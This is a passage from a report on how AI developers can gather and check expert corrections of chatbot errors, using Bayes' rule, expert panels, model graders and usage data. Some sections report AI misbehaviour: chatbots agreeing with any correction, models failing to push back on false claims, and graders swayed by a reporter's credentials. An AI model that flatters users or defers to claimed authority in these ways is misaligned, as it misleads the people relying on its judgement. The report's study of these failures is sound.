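3. Set the praise aside, since the aim is to find faults.
4. Have a model decide whether the remark would apply to anyone who asked the same question, or only to this user.
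5. Separate claims about facts from requests about style.
6. Rewrite each factual remark as a statement that makes sense without the conversation.
7. Combine duplicates, note conflicts and send the results to someone who can check them.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues carried out the second, third and fourth steps on English conversations from a collection of open datasets. The fourth step matters because many corrections only reflect one user's preferences. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The original recipe was not wrong, and other users may not want a vegan one. The filtering model classified 47.9% of the critical remarks as applying to all users. These would include complaints about faulty code, missing detail and false statements, so the share that concerns factual errors must be smaller.

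A human annotator checked 165 of the filter's decisions, found 86.1% right and 7.3% wrong, and lacked the knowledge to judge the remaining 6.7%. That last group would probably be larger if the corrections came from specialists, and it would include some of the most useful corrections.

*Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Intel that handles the later steps. In one example, a user asks who the US president is, the system answers Joe Biden, and the user replies, "Wrong, it is Donald Trump." A language model combines the question and the reply into a statement that Donald Trump is the president as of 2025. Including the year is sensible because it helps later readers judge whether the statement may have expired. The system stores style advice separately, merges repeated or conflicting feedback, and supplies the relevant corrections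 when someone asks a similar question. On 30 test questions about recent events, the average score rose from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5, although the researchers derived those questions from examples that already included the feedback.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. If the lawyer types "no, March 15", a model might rewrite this as "All US partnerships must file by March 15." That is wrong for a partnership whose tax year ends in June, which has until September. The lawyer left out the condition because it was obvious from the conversation. Pelc and colleagues' procedure also doesn't compare the rewritten statement with an independent source, so a mistaken user could put a false statement into the store. A developer should keep the user's original words beside the rewritten version and treat both as unconfirmed.

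Collecting corrections is useful only if the model couldn't find the same faults without the user. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by asking two models to improve 1,000 answers that users had criticised, once with the user's remark and once without it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the remark and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. The stronger model could therefore fix most of the problems by trying again, but it needed the user's remark in about a fifth of cases.

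These figures are rough because another model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's on the real conversations. Agreement was much better in a parallel experiment with errors that the researchers had planted. In that experiment, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96% of the problems with feedback and 86% without it, a smaller gain than in the real conversations.

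In the same experiments, a model grader often failed to prefer the answers that user corrections had repaired. The researchers selected the real conversations in which only the revision made with the user's remark had fixed the problem, then had the grader choose the better of the two revisions. It chose the one that fixed the problem in only 34% of the cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. The grader could also declare a tie, so not every failure was a vote for the worse answer. A lab that relied on such comparisons could still conclude that user corrections were worthless when they had repaired the answers.

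Logs contain only the corrections that users type. A lawyer who is only testing the chatbot may see the wrong date, decide the product is useless for tax work and close the window. To the developer, this conversation looks the same as one in which a business owner believed the date and left.

### Edits to drafts

When professionals use a chatbot to write something, they correct it for their own benefit. A lawyer who notices a wrong date in a draft letter to a client will change it before sending the letter. If the lawyer edits the draft inside the developer's product, the software can compare it with the final version and detect that "April 15" became "March 15". The lawyer does no extra work and has a good reason to get the date right, because a client will rely on the letter.

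Most edits have nothing to do with facts. The lawyer may also soften the opening, shorten a paragraph and remove a sentence that is true but would annoy the client. Changes to dates, amounts, names and citations are the most likely to reveal factual errors, but a new date may instead reflect something the client said on the phone that morning. After such a change, a developer could briefly ask the user whether the original was false or just unsuitable, but not often, because the question would interrupt the user's work.

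An unchanged draft is poor evidence that the draft was right, because the expert may not have read it. The Verge spoke to Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of Providence, a large US healthcare system, about software that expands doctors' shorthand into instructions for patients. It might turn "ASA 325 mg qd" into a sentence telling the patient to take an aspirin every day. Shah expects doctors to stop reading the patient's version after enough correct expansions, so nobody will notice if the software then takes "ASA" to mean something from anaesthesia.

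Missed errors can also spread. Shah described a note in which someone had accidentally recorded a positive cancer result as negative. An AI tool that read the patient's notes then repeated the mistake. A developer that learned from final documents would have counted the false result as approved by a professional.

### Panels, rewards and outside bodies

A developer can invite a panel of experts to look for errors instead of waiting for experts to come across them. The panel can cover a subject systematically, including answers that no user has complained about. It also records which answers were right, while complaints show only what somebody thought was wrong. Google used clinicians to inspect MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Corrado and Barral report that the clinicians found 7.4% of the questions unfit for testing because they lacked key information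 or had several plausible interpretations.

Expert review mainly takes specialists' time, which limits how much a panel can cover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. Three of the results had only one assessment each. Two reviewers of another result found no confirmed error, but one recommended minor revision and the other major revision because some steps were too compressed to check fully. A report with no objections may mean that the reviewer checked every line, or that they checked one calculation and trusted the rest. The audit therefore gives most weight to reports in which reviewers say what they left unchecked, and a developer should ask its panel to include this information.

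Products that already verify licences, as some medical ones do, can ask a few users with relevant qualifications to review an answer during their normal work. This is cheaper than recruiting experts separately, and the developer still knows something about who is answering. But a medical licence covers far more than one doctor's expertise, so a licensed doctor may not be an expert on the question. Busy doctors may also tap "correct" to get back to their patients, so the developer should keep these requests rare and let people skip them.

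Rewards are another way to make reporting worthwhile. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long offered $2.56 to the first person who finds an error in one of his books. This suits a book because everyone reads the same text and it contains a limited number of errors. A chatbot writes new text for every question, so someone who wants the money can keep asking about obscure subjects until it gets something wrong. The developer would pay for many valid but unimportant corrections and might still not hear about the partnership deadline.

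A small payment for reporting errors is more likely to attract people with spare time than a tax lawyer who bills by the hour. Developers could address this by paying more for errors that affect many users, or by offering rewards for one subject at a time. Either way, someone has to judge each claim, because the person who sent it is waiting for an answer. Payment also gives people a reason to invent errors, so a reward scheme needs fraud checks from the start.

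Professional bodies and charities can identify patterns across many cases, which individual users cannot. Mind, for example, objected to summaries about more than one condition. Such organisations may employ specialists and hear from people who followed bad advice. They need a named contact at the developer, because a report about a pattern will not fit a form designed for one sentence. Experts can also use public catalogues such as the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports about any company's system and lists the Med-Gemini mistake as *Incident 1164*.

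These channels still leave gaps. Small trades may have no organisation that monitors chatbots, and those that do will naturally concentrate on dangerous advice. A bakery owner with a correction about proving temperatures will probably have to use a button or a form.

### The kinds of errors specialists report

A form that asks only which statement is false will miss some of what specialists notice, as Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) show in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. Before the review by ten specialists, the researchers worked with three other scientists, each with at least 15 years of research experience, who judged a model's answers about their own papers. From 68 questions and answers, the team developed a schema of 20 error patterns in seven categories.

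One question concerned the shake-down tests of a microphone array, which check for faults before regular use. The model described tests in which 8 of 185 microphones had problems. The model developer on the team labelled the answer as lacking detail and missing crucial information. The scientist agreed that it was incomplete but also marked an error of chronology. The answer had left out the main shake-down test, which came first and gave the team most of its lessons about improving the array.

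Other patterns in the schema include invented technical terms, fabricated citations, real citations attached to the wrong claim, and failures to combine several papers correctly. Specialists can also recognise when an answer reverses cause and effect or confuses two similar theories. "Basilar ganglia" would fit under invented terms. A general label such as "inaccurate" would group it with a wrong date, though the two errors may have different causes and need different fixes.

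Omissions need their own label because an answer can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. The liver-test summaries had this fault if they gave ranges that were right for some people without specifying which people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted a starker omission by removing the condition from a database command that deletes inactive users, which left a command that deletes every user.

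The schema may also help experts find more errors. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues showed it to the ten specialists, it appeared to help them notice problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle hallucinations and citation errors. But this was a small group of scientists reading about their own papers, so they had good reason to pay attention. Twenty options would be too many for a busy expert, so a public form could offer five or six, such as a wrong fact, an outdated fact, an invented term or source, a misreported source, a wrong order or cause, and a misleading omission. A panel that reviews answers one by one could use the full list.

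### A minimum useful record

A correction from any channel is of little use if a reviewer cannot reconstruct what the user saw. The table shows a record for the lawyer's report, assuming the partnership is in the United States and its tax year is the calendar year.

| Field | The lawyer's report |
|---|---|
| Question | "When does a small partnership have to file its annual return for 2026?" |
| Exact statement | "The partnership must file Form 1065 by April 15, 2027." |
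| Model and date | The exact version that produced the answer; 3 December 2026 |
| Web search | Off |
| Type of error | Wrong fact, possibly outdated |
| Proposed correction | March 15, 2027, if the tax year is the calendar year |
| Source | Internal Revenue Code, section 6072(b) |
| Basis of knowledge | Tax lawyer who has filed dozens of these returns; knew the date without looking it up |
| Consent | The developer may check the report and use it in tests, without the lawyer's name |

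The software already records the question, the model version, the date and whether search was on. The lawyer would only have to select the exact statement with the cursor, type the correction, the source and a few words about their experience, and make two choices from menus. Someone reporting an error from a screenshot would have to enter more by hand and might have to leave the model version blank.

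The recorded statement has to match what appeared on the screen. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an objection to one of OpenAI's proofs that seemed serious until someone looked at the typeset manuscript. Software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, but that formula was not in the proof, and it was withdrawn in the audit. A lost minus sign or "not" in a copied chatbot answer could cause the same confusion, so the record should keep the original formatting or an image as well as the text.

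The user's question matters because the same sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another. April 15 is the usual deadline for individuals in the United States, so a reviewer who saw only that date in the answer might reject the lawyer's correction. The model version and the date of the conversation help the developer see whether a later model has already fixed the problem. For the same reason, Sienicki and Sienicki tied their audit to a dated manuscript and a particular version of its accompanying code.

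The record should show whether search was on, because this helps locate the cause of the error. If search was off, the model produced the date from its training. Otherwise, one of the pages it opened may have contained the error, so the record should include those pages too. For partnership returns, April 15 was the correct deadline until Congress made it a month earlier for tax years beginning after 2015, and an old web page could still give that date. The lawyer's source lets a reviewer see which rule applies now.

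The basis of knowledge should describe how the person knows this particular fact. A job title is not enough, since a "tax lawyer" may work only on inheritance. The basis should also mention any help from AI. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish reviews that people wrote alone, reviews they wrote with AI assistance, and reviews in which AI did most of the analysis before a person checked and adopted it. If the lawyer learned of the March deadline by asking a second chatbot, the report may still be right, but it is weaker evidence than one based on the lawyer's own experience.

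Each report should record the expert's consent from the start, because the developer may want to use the report in several ways. A lawyer, for example, might let a reviewer read the question but object to training on a client letter from later in the same conversation.

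## Checking whether a correction is right

A complete report tells the developer what the user objected to and why, but the user may still be wrong. The tax lawyer could be thinking of a different kind of business, or of a deadline that Congress has since moved. A correction is therefore only evidence that a statement is false. How much the developer should trust it depends on how often the user objects to false statements, how often they object to true ones, and how common false statements are.

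### How much an objection proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these three quantities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot makes 10,000 statements about tax and 5% of them are false. A specialist who reads them all objects to 60% of the false statements and 1% of the true ones. That makes 300 correct objections and 95 mistaken ones, so an objection has about a 76% chance of being right. If a lay user objects to 10% of the false statements and 2% of the true ones, an objection has only about a 21% chance of being right. The table adds three more cases.

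| Who objects | Statements that are false | Justified objections | False alarms | Chance that an objection is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 5% | 300 | 95 | 76% |
| One lay user | 5% | 50 | 190 | 21% |
| Two independent specialists, both objecting | 5% | 180 | 1 | Over 99% |
| One specialist | 1% | 60 | 99 | 38% |
| Two independent specialists, both objecting | 1% | 36 | 1 | 97% |

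The calculation is quicker with odds. Before anyone objects, the odds that a statement is false are 1 to 19. The specialist is 60 times as likely to object to a false statement as to a true one, so an objection multiplies the odds by 60. That gives odds of 60 to 19, or a 76% probability that the statement is false. The lay user's objection multiplies the odds by only 5.

Because most statements are true, a low false-alarm rate matters a lot. If the specialist caught 90% of the false statements rather than 60%, an objection would be right 83% of the time. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.5% instead would raise the figure to 86%.

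As models improve, false alarms make up a larger share of reports. The specialist in the fourth row is as good as the one in the first, but has fewer errors to find. A developer could mistake the resulting fall in the share of confirmed reports, from 76% to 38%, for a sign that its users had become careless.

Both error rates in the table are realistic. OpenAI found that 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims and 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's were incorrect on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing on. Its later figures for GPT-5.2 were below 1%.

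However, the hypothetical specialist may be more accurate than real ones. At the rates Dong and colleagues measured for teachers, an objection would multiply the odds of an error by only about 4. A lawyer judging a date will probably do better than a teacher rating the pacing of a video, but a developer should measure the false-alarm rate before relying on it.

The figure for two specialists also assumes that they make their mistakes independently. Suppose both lawyers learned the rules from the same outdated textbook, and it causes half of the first lawyer's false alarms. The second lawyer would repeat about 48 of the 95, and a joint objection would be right about 79% of the time, barely more often than one lawyer's objection.

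### Estimating a reporter's competence

To use Bayes' rule, a developer needs some idea of how reliable each reporter is. Asking reporters is the easiest way to find out, but their self-assessments are a poor guide. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who felt more familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Professionals' self-assessments are not much better.

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops with 123 people from fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. Participants introduced themselves briefly, then privately rated how well they and each of the others would answer factual questions about the workshop's subject. Self-ratings correlated strongly with colleagues' ratings (0.68 to 0.94), but colleagues' ratings predicted accuracy poorly. In the first round of questions, the correlation between those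 ratings and the size of participants' errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 across the six workshops, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people and five to ten questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. In four of the six, the more highly rated people did somewhat better. All the participants worked in or near the field, so the result is weak evidence about how specialists compare with lay users. It still gives a developer reason not to rank specialists by seniority. A study of 76 people, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, likewise found no clear difference in accuracy by title, employer or age. Those who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matched their results more closely.

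A licence is harder to fake than a self-description, and some evidence supports checking for one. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* tested how well people recognised skin that moisture had softened around a wound. Those with a relevant formal qualification were right 85% of the time, compared with 73% for those with little work experience. Qualifications and confidence in one's own diagnoses made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, but years of work did not. However, the qualification was closely related to the task, and a general medical licence may predict accuracy much less well. Many fields, including the bakery owner's, have no licence to check.

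A developer can also try to infer expertise from the conversation, which takes none of the user's time. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) inferred it from a language model's judgment, sentence length and jargon, and found that experts wrote longer messages with more technical terms. *ExPerT* (2026) combines typing behaviour with the content of the user's questions to place users on a five-point scale from novice to expert.

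These methods, which researchers developed to tailor answers to the reader, may work badly on corrections. They could mistake a lawyer who types "no, march 15" for a novice, or a business owner who repeats the chatbot's terminology for an expert. A chatbot's replies can also assume too much knowledge. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) examined 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and compared the expertise users showed with the level the replies seemed to assume. The replies assumed too much in 57.4% of conversations and too little in 4.2%.

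The most direct evidence is how well a person judges statements that the developer already knows to be true or false. A test made of these statements has to be hard enough to separate specialists from everyone else. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* recommends testing novices too, because a high score means little if novices also do well. A test for tax lawyers should therefore contain errors that business owners miss, and the developer should try it on some business owners to make sure.

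Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires testing a reviewer on many true statements. A reviewer who accepts 100 out of 100 could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. If the rate were 3% instead of 1%, the specialist's objection in the first row of the table would be right only 51% of the time. A paid panel can review several hundred statements, but a lawyer who reports one error a year will never review that many. For occasional reporters, the developer can use the average rate for similar people whose reports it has already checked.

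### Estimating accuracy and truth together

Known answers are scarcest in the specialised fields where expert users are most helpful. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way to manage without them. They wanted to estimate how often different observers made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the true answers. Applied to corrections, their method starts with several reviewers' verdicts on the same statements and estimates both how reliable each reviewer is and which statements are false:

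1. Guess which statements are false, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate how often each reviewer objects to false statements and to true ones.
3. Use these rates in Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each statement is false.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, using the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

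In the third step, every statement starts with the same odds of being false. An objection from a reviewer with detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f* multiplies those odds by *d*/*f*. If the reviewer accepts the statement, that multiplies the odds by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*).

Suppose the method estimates that 5% of statements are false, that reviewers A and B each catch 80% of false statements and object to 2% of true ones, and that reviewer C catches 50% and objects to 20%. If only A objects to a statement, the odds that it is false are 1/19 × 0.80/0.02 × 0.20/0.98 × 0.50/0.80, or about 0.27, which is a probability of 21%. If only C objects, the probability is about 0.5%. A majority vote would dismiss both objections by two to one, although A's deserves another look.

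The method requires several people to judge each statement, with a record of who accepted it and who objected. Most reports to a developer come from one person about one answer, and silence from other users does not mean that they accepted the answer. The method therefore suits a panel much better than individual user reports.

The method also assumes that reviewers make their errors independently. If five reviewers share a misconception and a sixth knows better, it will tend to rate the five as reliable and the sixth as error-prone. It will then give the sixth reviewer's later objections less weight, even though that reviewer may be the only real expert on the panel.

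Shared errors can be a serious problem when the reviewers are language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of votes and *r* is their average correlation, shows that the nine models' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

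When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% of the answers right on this task, while a simple majority vote got 72.0%. On a different reasoning task, the method got 89.5% and the vote 88.7%. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth about four to six independent votes on such tasks, so human panels also share errors, but less than models do.

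A developer can reduce the problem by mixing some statements with known answers into the panel's work. If the five reviewers get those wrong and the sixth gets them right, their reliability estimates will reflect that as well as who agrees with whom.

### Asking a model to decide

A model grader is cheaper than a specialist and can check a claim at any hour. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that graders from different companies often make the same mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing graders on a small set of trusted examples to find their shared errors.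 Confirmed corrections from experts would make good examples.

The 75% agreement on factual claims between people and OpenAI's web-connected grader may understate how often they agree on routine ones. The grader marked at most about 13% of claims as incorrect for any of the four models in OpenAI's comparison, and people tended to find even fewer errors. The two could hardly have disagreed about a quarter of ordinary claims, so the sample behind the 75% figure probably contained more doubtful claims than usual. But expert corrections also tend to concern doubtful claims, so 75% may be the better guide for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update to its models, still relies on a web-connected grader but gives no newer figure for its agreement with people.

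### The repair experiment

A developer could also have a model revise its answer to follow the user's correction, then have a grader judge whether the revision is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this in the user feedback experiments described earlier. Their results suggest that a grader is least reliable in cases where the model most needs the user's help.

To know exactly what was wrong with each answer, they planted the errors themselves. They took 500 difficult questions, on subjects such as software, mathematics and logic puzzles, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer:

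- one that swapped a cause and its effect
- one that left out a crucial detail
- one that replaced a name, number or other key item with a plausible but wrong one
- one that reversed a logical relationship, such as "greater than" and "less than"

People checked 64 of the 2,000 faulty answers and judged 92% of that sample clearly wrong. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote short, casual complaints like those a user might type. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a complaint that gave the correct information and once without, as in the test on real conversations.

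A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, served as the grader. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other revision did not, so the grader should always have chosen the one made with feedback.

| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Grader chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% of 205 cases |
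| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 43% or 49% | 78% or 81% | 81% of 574 cases |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 cases |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 cases |

Some cells in the second row have two figures because the paper's text and tables disagree. Less specific complaints also helped, but not as much. Pointing out the problem without giving the correct answer raised the repair rate for planted errors by about 6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 17 for Qwen3-8B. Just saying that the answer was wrong raised it by about 3 and 10 points.

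Few of the grader's failures were ties. In the real conversations with Gemini 3 Flash, it chose the unrepaired answer 63% of the time and declared a tie 3% of the time. Yet it could recognise the planted errors when it compared an original answer with the faulty version, choosing the original at least 96% of the time. Two revisions differ in many more ways, and those made without feedback contained more changes of style, which seem to have influenced the grader.

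The researchers also found that a model has more trouble judging repairs it could not make alone. They had Gemini 3 Flash grade pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct revision 88% of the time if it could fix the same error without help, and 72% of the time if it had needed feedback. This is a problem for anyone collecting expert corrections, because the most valuable ones concern errors the model cannot find by itself.

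The results from real conversations are much less certain than those from planted errors, because the model that judged whether each revision had fixed the problem agreed less well with a person. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations, based on 63 examples. Some of the answers the model judged fixed may therefore not have been, and the grader may have been right to reject them.

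Nobody checked whether the real users' complaints were correct, either. If a user was wrong and the model adopted the false correction, the result could count as a successful repair. The complaints also covered more than factual errors. No person repeated the grader's comparisons, because the annotators found the answers too long and the subjects too varied to compare reliably. The rates of 34% and 54% are therefore rough, and the rates of 55% and 81% for planted errors are better evidence. Even those are too low for a developer to let the grader discard corrections on its own.

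### Credentials and agreement

A grader may also give too much weight to who made the correction. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 openly available models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, adding one line saying that a person of a certain rank thought a particular answer was correct. In medicine, the ranks ran from first-year student to board-certified physician.

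Without a hint, one small version of DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 54.3% of the medical exam questions in MedQA. A wrong hint from a first-year student lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, while one from a board-certified physician lowered it by 35.6 points. The physician's hint also made the model more confident overall. A correct hint from the physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points.

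The largest models in the experiment had 32 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may behave differently. The researchers read each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the options, without letting it write out its reasoning, which may have put reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some models scored higher with a wrong hint than with none, which suggests that their scores without hints were not very reliable.

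Giving weight to a physician's opinion is reasonable, as the Bayes example shows. But if a developer has already allowed for the reporter's credentials and the grader then agrees with the correction because of them, the developer counts the credentials twice. The grader should therefore see the question, the disputed statement and any sources, but not the reporter's title. The developer can still use the title for other purposes, such as deciding which reports to check first.

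Hiding a user's title from the grader may not be enough to prevent bias, because writing style can also suggest expertise. Mammen and colleagues found a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished expert-sounding writing from casual writing, even when neither mentioned a credential. When they suppressed this pattern, misleading hints from experts had less effect. A confident, technical style might also influence a grader, so it is safer to show the grader a plain restatement of the correction.

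A chatbot's reaction to a correction doesn't show whether the correction is right. If the lawyer types "no, it's March 15" and the chatbot replies "You're right", it might have said the same about a wrong date. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, with prompts from supposed students and professors who wanted reading material about a false statement. Only 65.3% of the replies pushed back, and 29.4% of all replies mixed pushback with praise or agreement. Professors may also have received fewer explicit refutations than students. A developer can get a more useful answer by asking about the statement directly in a new conversation, but the model that answers may make the same error.

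### When specialists disagree

If one specialist objects to a statement and another accepts it, the split doesn't settle whether the statement is false, and it isn't enough reason to keep the model's answer. With the invented rates used earlier, the statement would still have a 56% chance of being false if 5% of all statements were false, and about a 20% chance if only 1% were.

Human verdicts can also be wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) looked at two datasets in which people had marked whether summaries contained hallucinations. Two reviewers re-examined the cases in which GPT, Gemini and the original human label did not all agree. The reviewers agreed with each other 88% of the time on one dataset and 83% on the other, and the models' measured accuracy rose under the new labels. The researchers kept the original label wherever both models agreed with it, so they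 would have missed any error that the models shared with the first annotators.

Specialists who disagree may have read the question differently. One tax lawyer may have assumed that the partnership uses the calendar year, and the other that its tax year ends in June. Talking can resolve such differences, but the specialists should record their own answers first so that the more senior person does not decide the outcome. Burgman and colleagues ran six workshops in which participants answered privately, saw and usually discussed the group's answers, then answered privately again. Average accuracy improved in all six.

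### A procedure for checking reports

A developer could combine these checks in a procedure that settles easy cases quickly and saves specialists' time for difficult ones:

1. Restate the disputed claim with its date and conditions, and compare the restatement with the user's original words.
2. Check the user's source, or look for an authoritative one if the user gave none.
3. If the sources do not settle the question, ask a second specialist who does not know what the first one said.
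4. If the specialists disagree, let them compare reasons, and ask a third if necessary.
5. Mark the correction as confirmed, rejected, disputed or not yet checked, and record why.

The second step is enough to check the tax lawyer's report. A reviewer can open section 6072(b) of the Internal Revenue Code, check that it is the current version and find the March deadline. Software can do part of this work. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of how models use search results, a program first checks that any quotation appears word for word on the saved page. A language model then looks for support that the program may have missed, and must quote the page for each finding. The model can only pass answers, so unfavourable findings go to a person. People also regrade a random tenth of the model's passes without seeing its verdict, until they have confirmed 300.

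The same rule would suit corrections. A model could report that an official source supports the expert, but it should not reject a correction just because it found no such source, since much professional knowledge is unpublished. A person should still judge whether a source is trustworthy, especially since someone trying to plant a falsehood can also supply one.

For the third step, it is better to ask the second lawyer when the return is due before showing either date. Asking "A colleague says this date is wrong. Do you agree?" invites the second lawyer to defer to the first lawyer. If the task is to review a finished answer, the developer can mix it with other answers, some known to be right and some known to be wrong. The second lawyer's verdicts on those other answers will also help to measure their detection and false-alarm rates.

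A report should be labelled "disputed" only if competent people have looked at the question and still disagree. If two lawyers cannot agree whether an expense is deductible, the developer should not train the model to present either view as settled. The model could explain the disagreement and what it depends on. Reports that nobody has examined should be labelled "not yet checked", or many ordinary errors will be labelled as disputed.

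The developer should keep rejected corrections, along with the evidence against them. The developer needs them to calculate false-alarm rates, and a correction that is wrong today may become right when a law changes. A second reviewer should re-examine a random sample without knowing the first decision. If several tax lawyers who do not know one another object to the same date and one reviewer rejects every report, the reviewer may be relying on an outdated rule.

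## What corrections reveal about the true error rate

The number of errors users report depends on who saw the errors as well as on how many there were. If a developer confirms 86 reported errors in programming and 73 in tax law over the same period, and the chatbot gave equally many answers in each field, it could be badly wrong to conclude that the chatbot is slightly less reliable in programming.

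### From errors to reports

For any group of users, the expected number of correct reports is a product of four quantities:

expected reports = answers given × error rate × detection rate × reporting rate

The error rate is the share of answers that contain a factual error, and the reporting rate is the share of recognised errors that the group reports to the developer. Adding the results for expert and lay users gives the total for a field.

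The table shows an invented example. Experts notice 60% of the errors they encounter, while lay users notice only 5% because nobody has asked them to look for errors. Both groups report 2% of the errors they notice.

| | Programming | Tax law |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong answers | 20,000 (2%) | 60,000 (6%) |
| Wrong answers seen by experts | 6,000 (30%) | 1,200 (2%) |
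| Errors experts notice | 3,600 | 720 |
| Reports from experts | 72 | 14 |
| Wrong answers seen by lay users | 14,000 | 58,800 |
| Errors lay users notice | 700 | 2,940 |
| Reports from lay users | 14 | 59 |
| All correct reports | 86 | 73 |

Tax law has three times as many errors as programming but fewer reports. There is one report for about every 230 wrong answers in programming and about every 820 in tax law. These error rates are higher than those of recent models with web access, but dividing both error rates by ten would also divide both report counts by ten, so the comparison would not change.

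Experts send 84% of the programming reports, but lay users send 80% of the tax reports. The tax reports will therefore mostly concern errors that someone can notice without knowing tax law, such as an answer that contradicts itself. They are unlikely to include the wrong partnership deadline.

A developer watching one field over time can be misled in the same way. If several accounting firms sign up and experts' share of the tax answers rises from 2% to 10%, the expected number of reports rises from 73 to 126, although the model is no worse. Reports can also fall faster than errors do. If a new model makes half as many errors, but the remaining ones are subtler and half as likely to be detected, reports will fall by three quarters.

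The formula leaves out false alarms, so it applies only to corrections that somebody has checked. Suppose experts object to 1% of right answers and lay users to 2%, and both again report 2% of their objections. The developer would then receive about 333 mistaken reports in programming and 372 in tax law. With the correct reports included, the unchecked totals would be similar, at about 420 in programming and 445 in tax law.

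### Who uses the product

The example assumes that programmers see far more of the answers in their field than tax lawyers see in theirs. Real usage is at least that uneven across occupations. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares the tasks in conversations with Anthropic's Claude to the jobs people hold in the United States. Computing and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of jobs but 32.3% of consumer conversations and 51.7% of business traffic through Anthropic's programming interface. Healthcare practitioners account for 6.2% of jobs and 3.0% of consumer conversations, and legal occupations for 0.8% and 0.6%.

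These shares describe the subjects of conversations, not the occupations of users, and a business owner may ask about law. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that managers made up 23% of respondents in a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, while management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Computing workers were about 30% of respondents, similar to their share of usage. Programming questions may therefore come largely from programmers, but an AI developer cannot assume that tax questions come largely from tax professionals.

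Within a profession, the people who see the most answers may not be those who know the most. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied more than 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise, and found that early-career workers sent many more messages than senior employees. Seniority is a poor guide to accuracy among experienced specialists, but a first-year associate has had less time to learn which partnerships have unusual deadlines. Among public companies in the United States, adopters were also larger and spent more on research than non-adopters, so trades made up mostly of small firms will be harder to see in such data.

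The mix of users changes too. Between December 2024 and February 2026, the computing share of Claude's consumer conversations rose from 28% to 36%, then fell to 32%, which Yin and Ogut attribute mainly to new products that brought in different users. Anthropic also found that tax conversations were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline for individuals, as on an average day in May. A developer who compared reports of tax errors from April and May would see a steep fall even if the answers had not changed. At weekends, use shifts from business letters and slides towards medical questions and investment advice, subjects on which most people are lay users.

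### What experts ask

Even a perfect count of the errors experts see would not give the error rate for everyone else, because experts ask different questions. A tax lawyer doesn't need to ask when an ordinary partnership must file, but might ask about one that dissolved in August and had a foreign partner. If a chatbot gets 12% of questions like that wrong, but only 6% of the questions business owners ask, a developer who applied the lawyers' rate to business owners would estimate twice their actual error rate.

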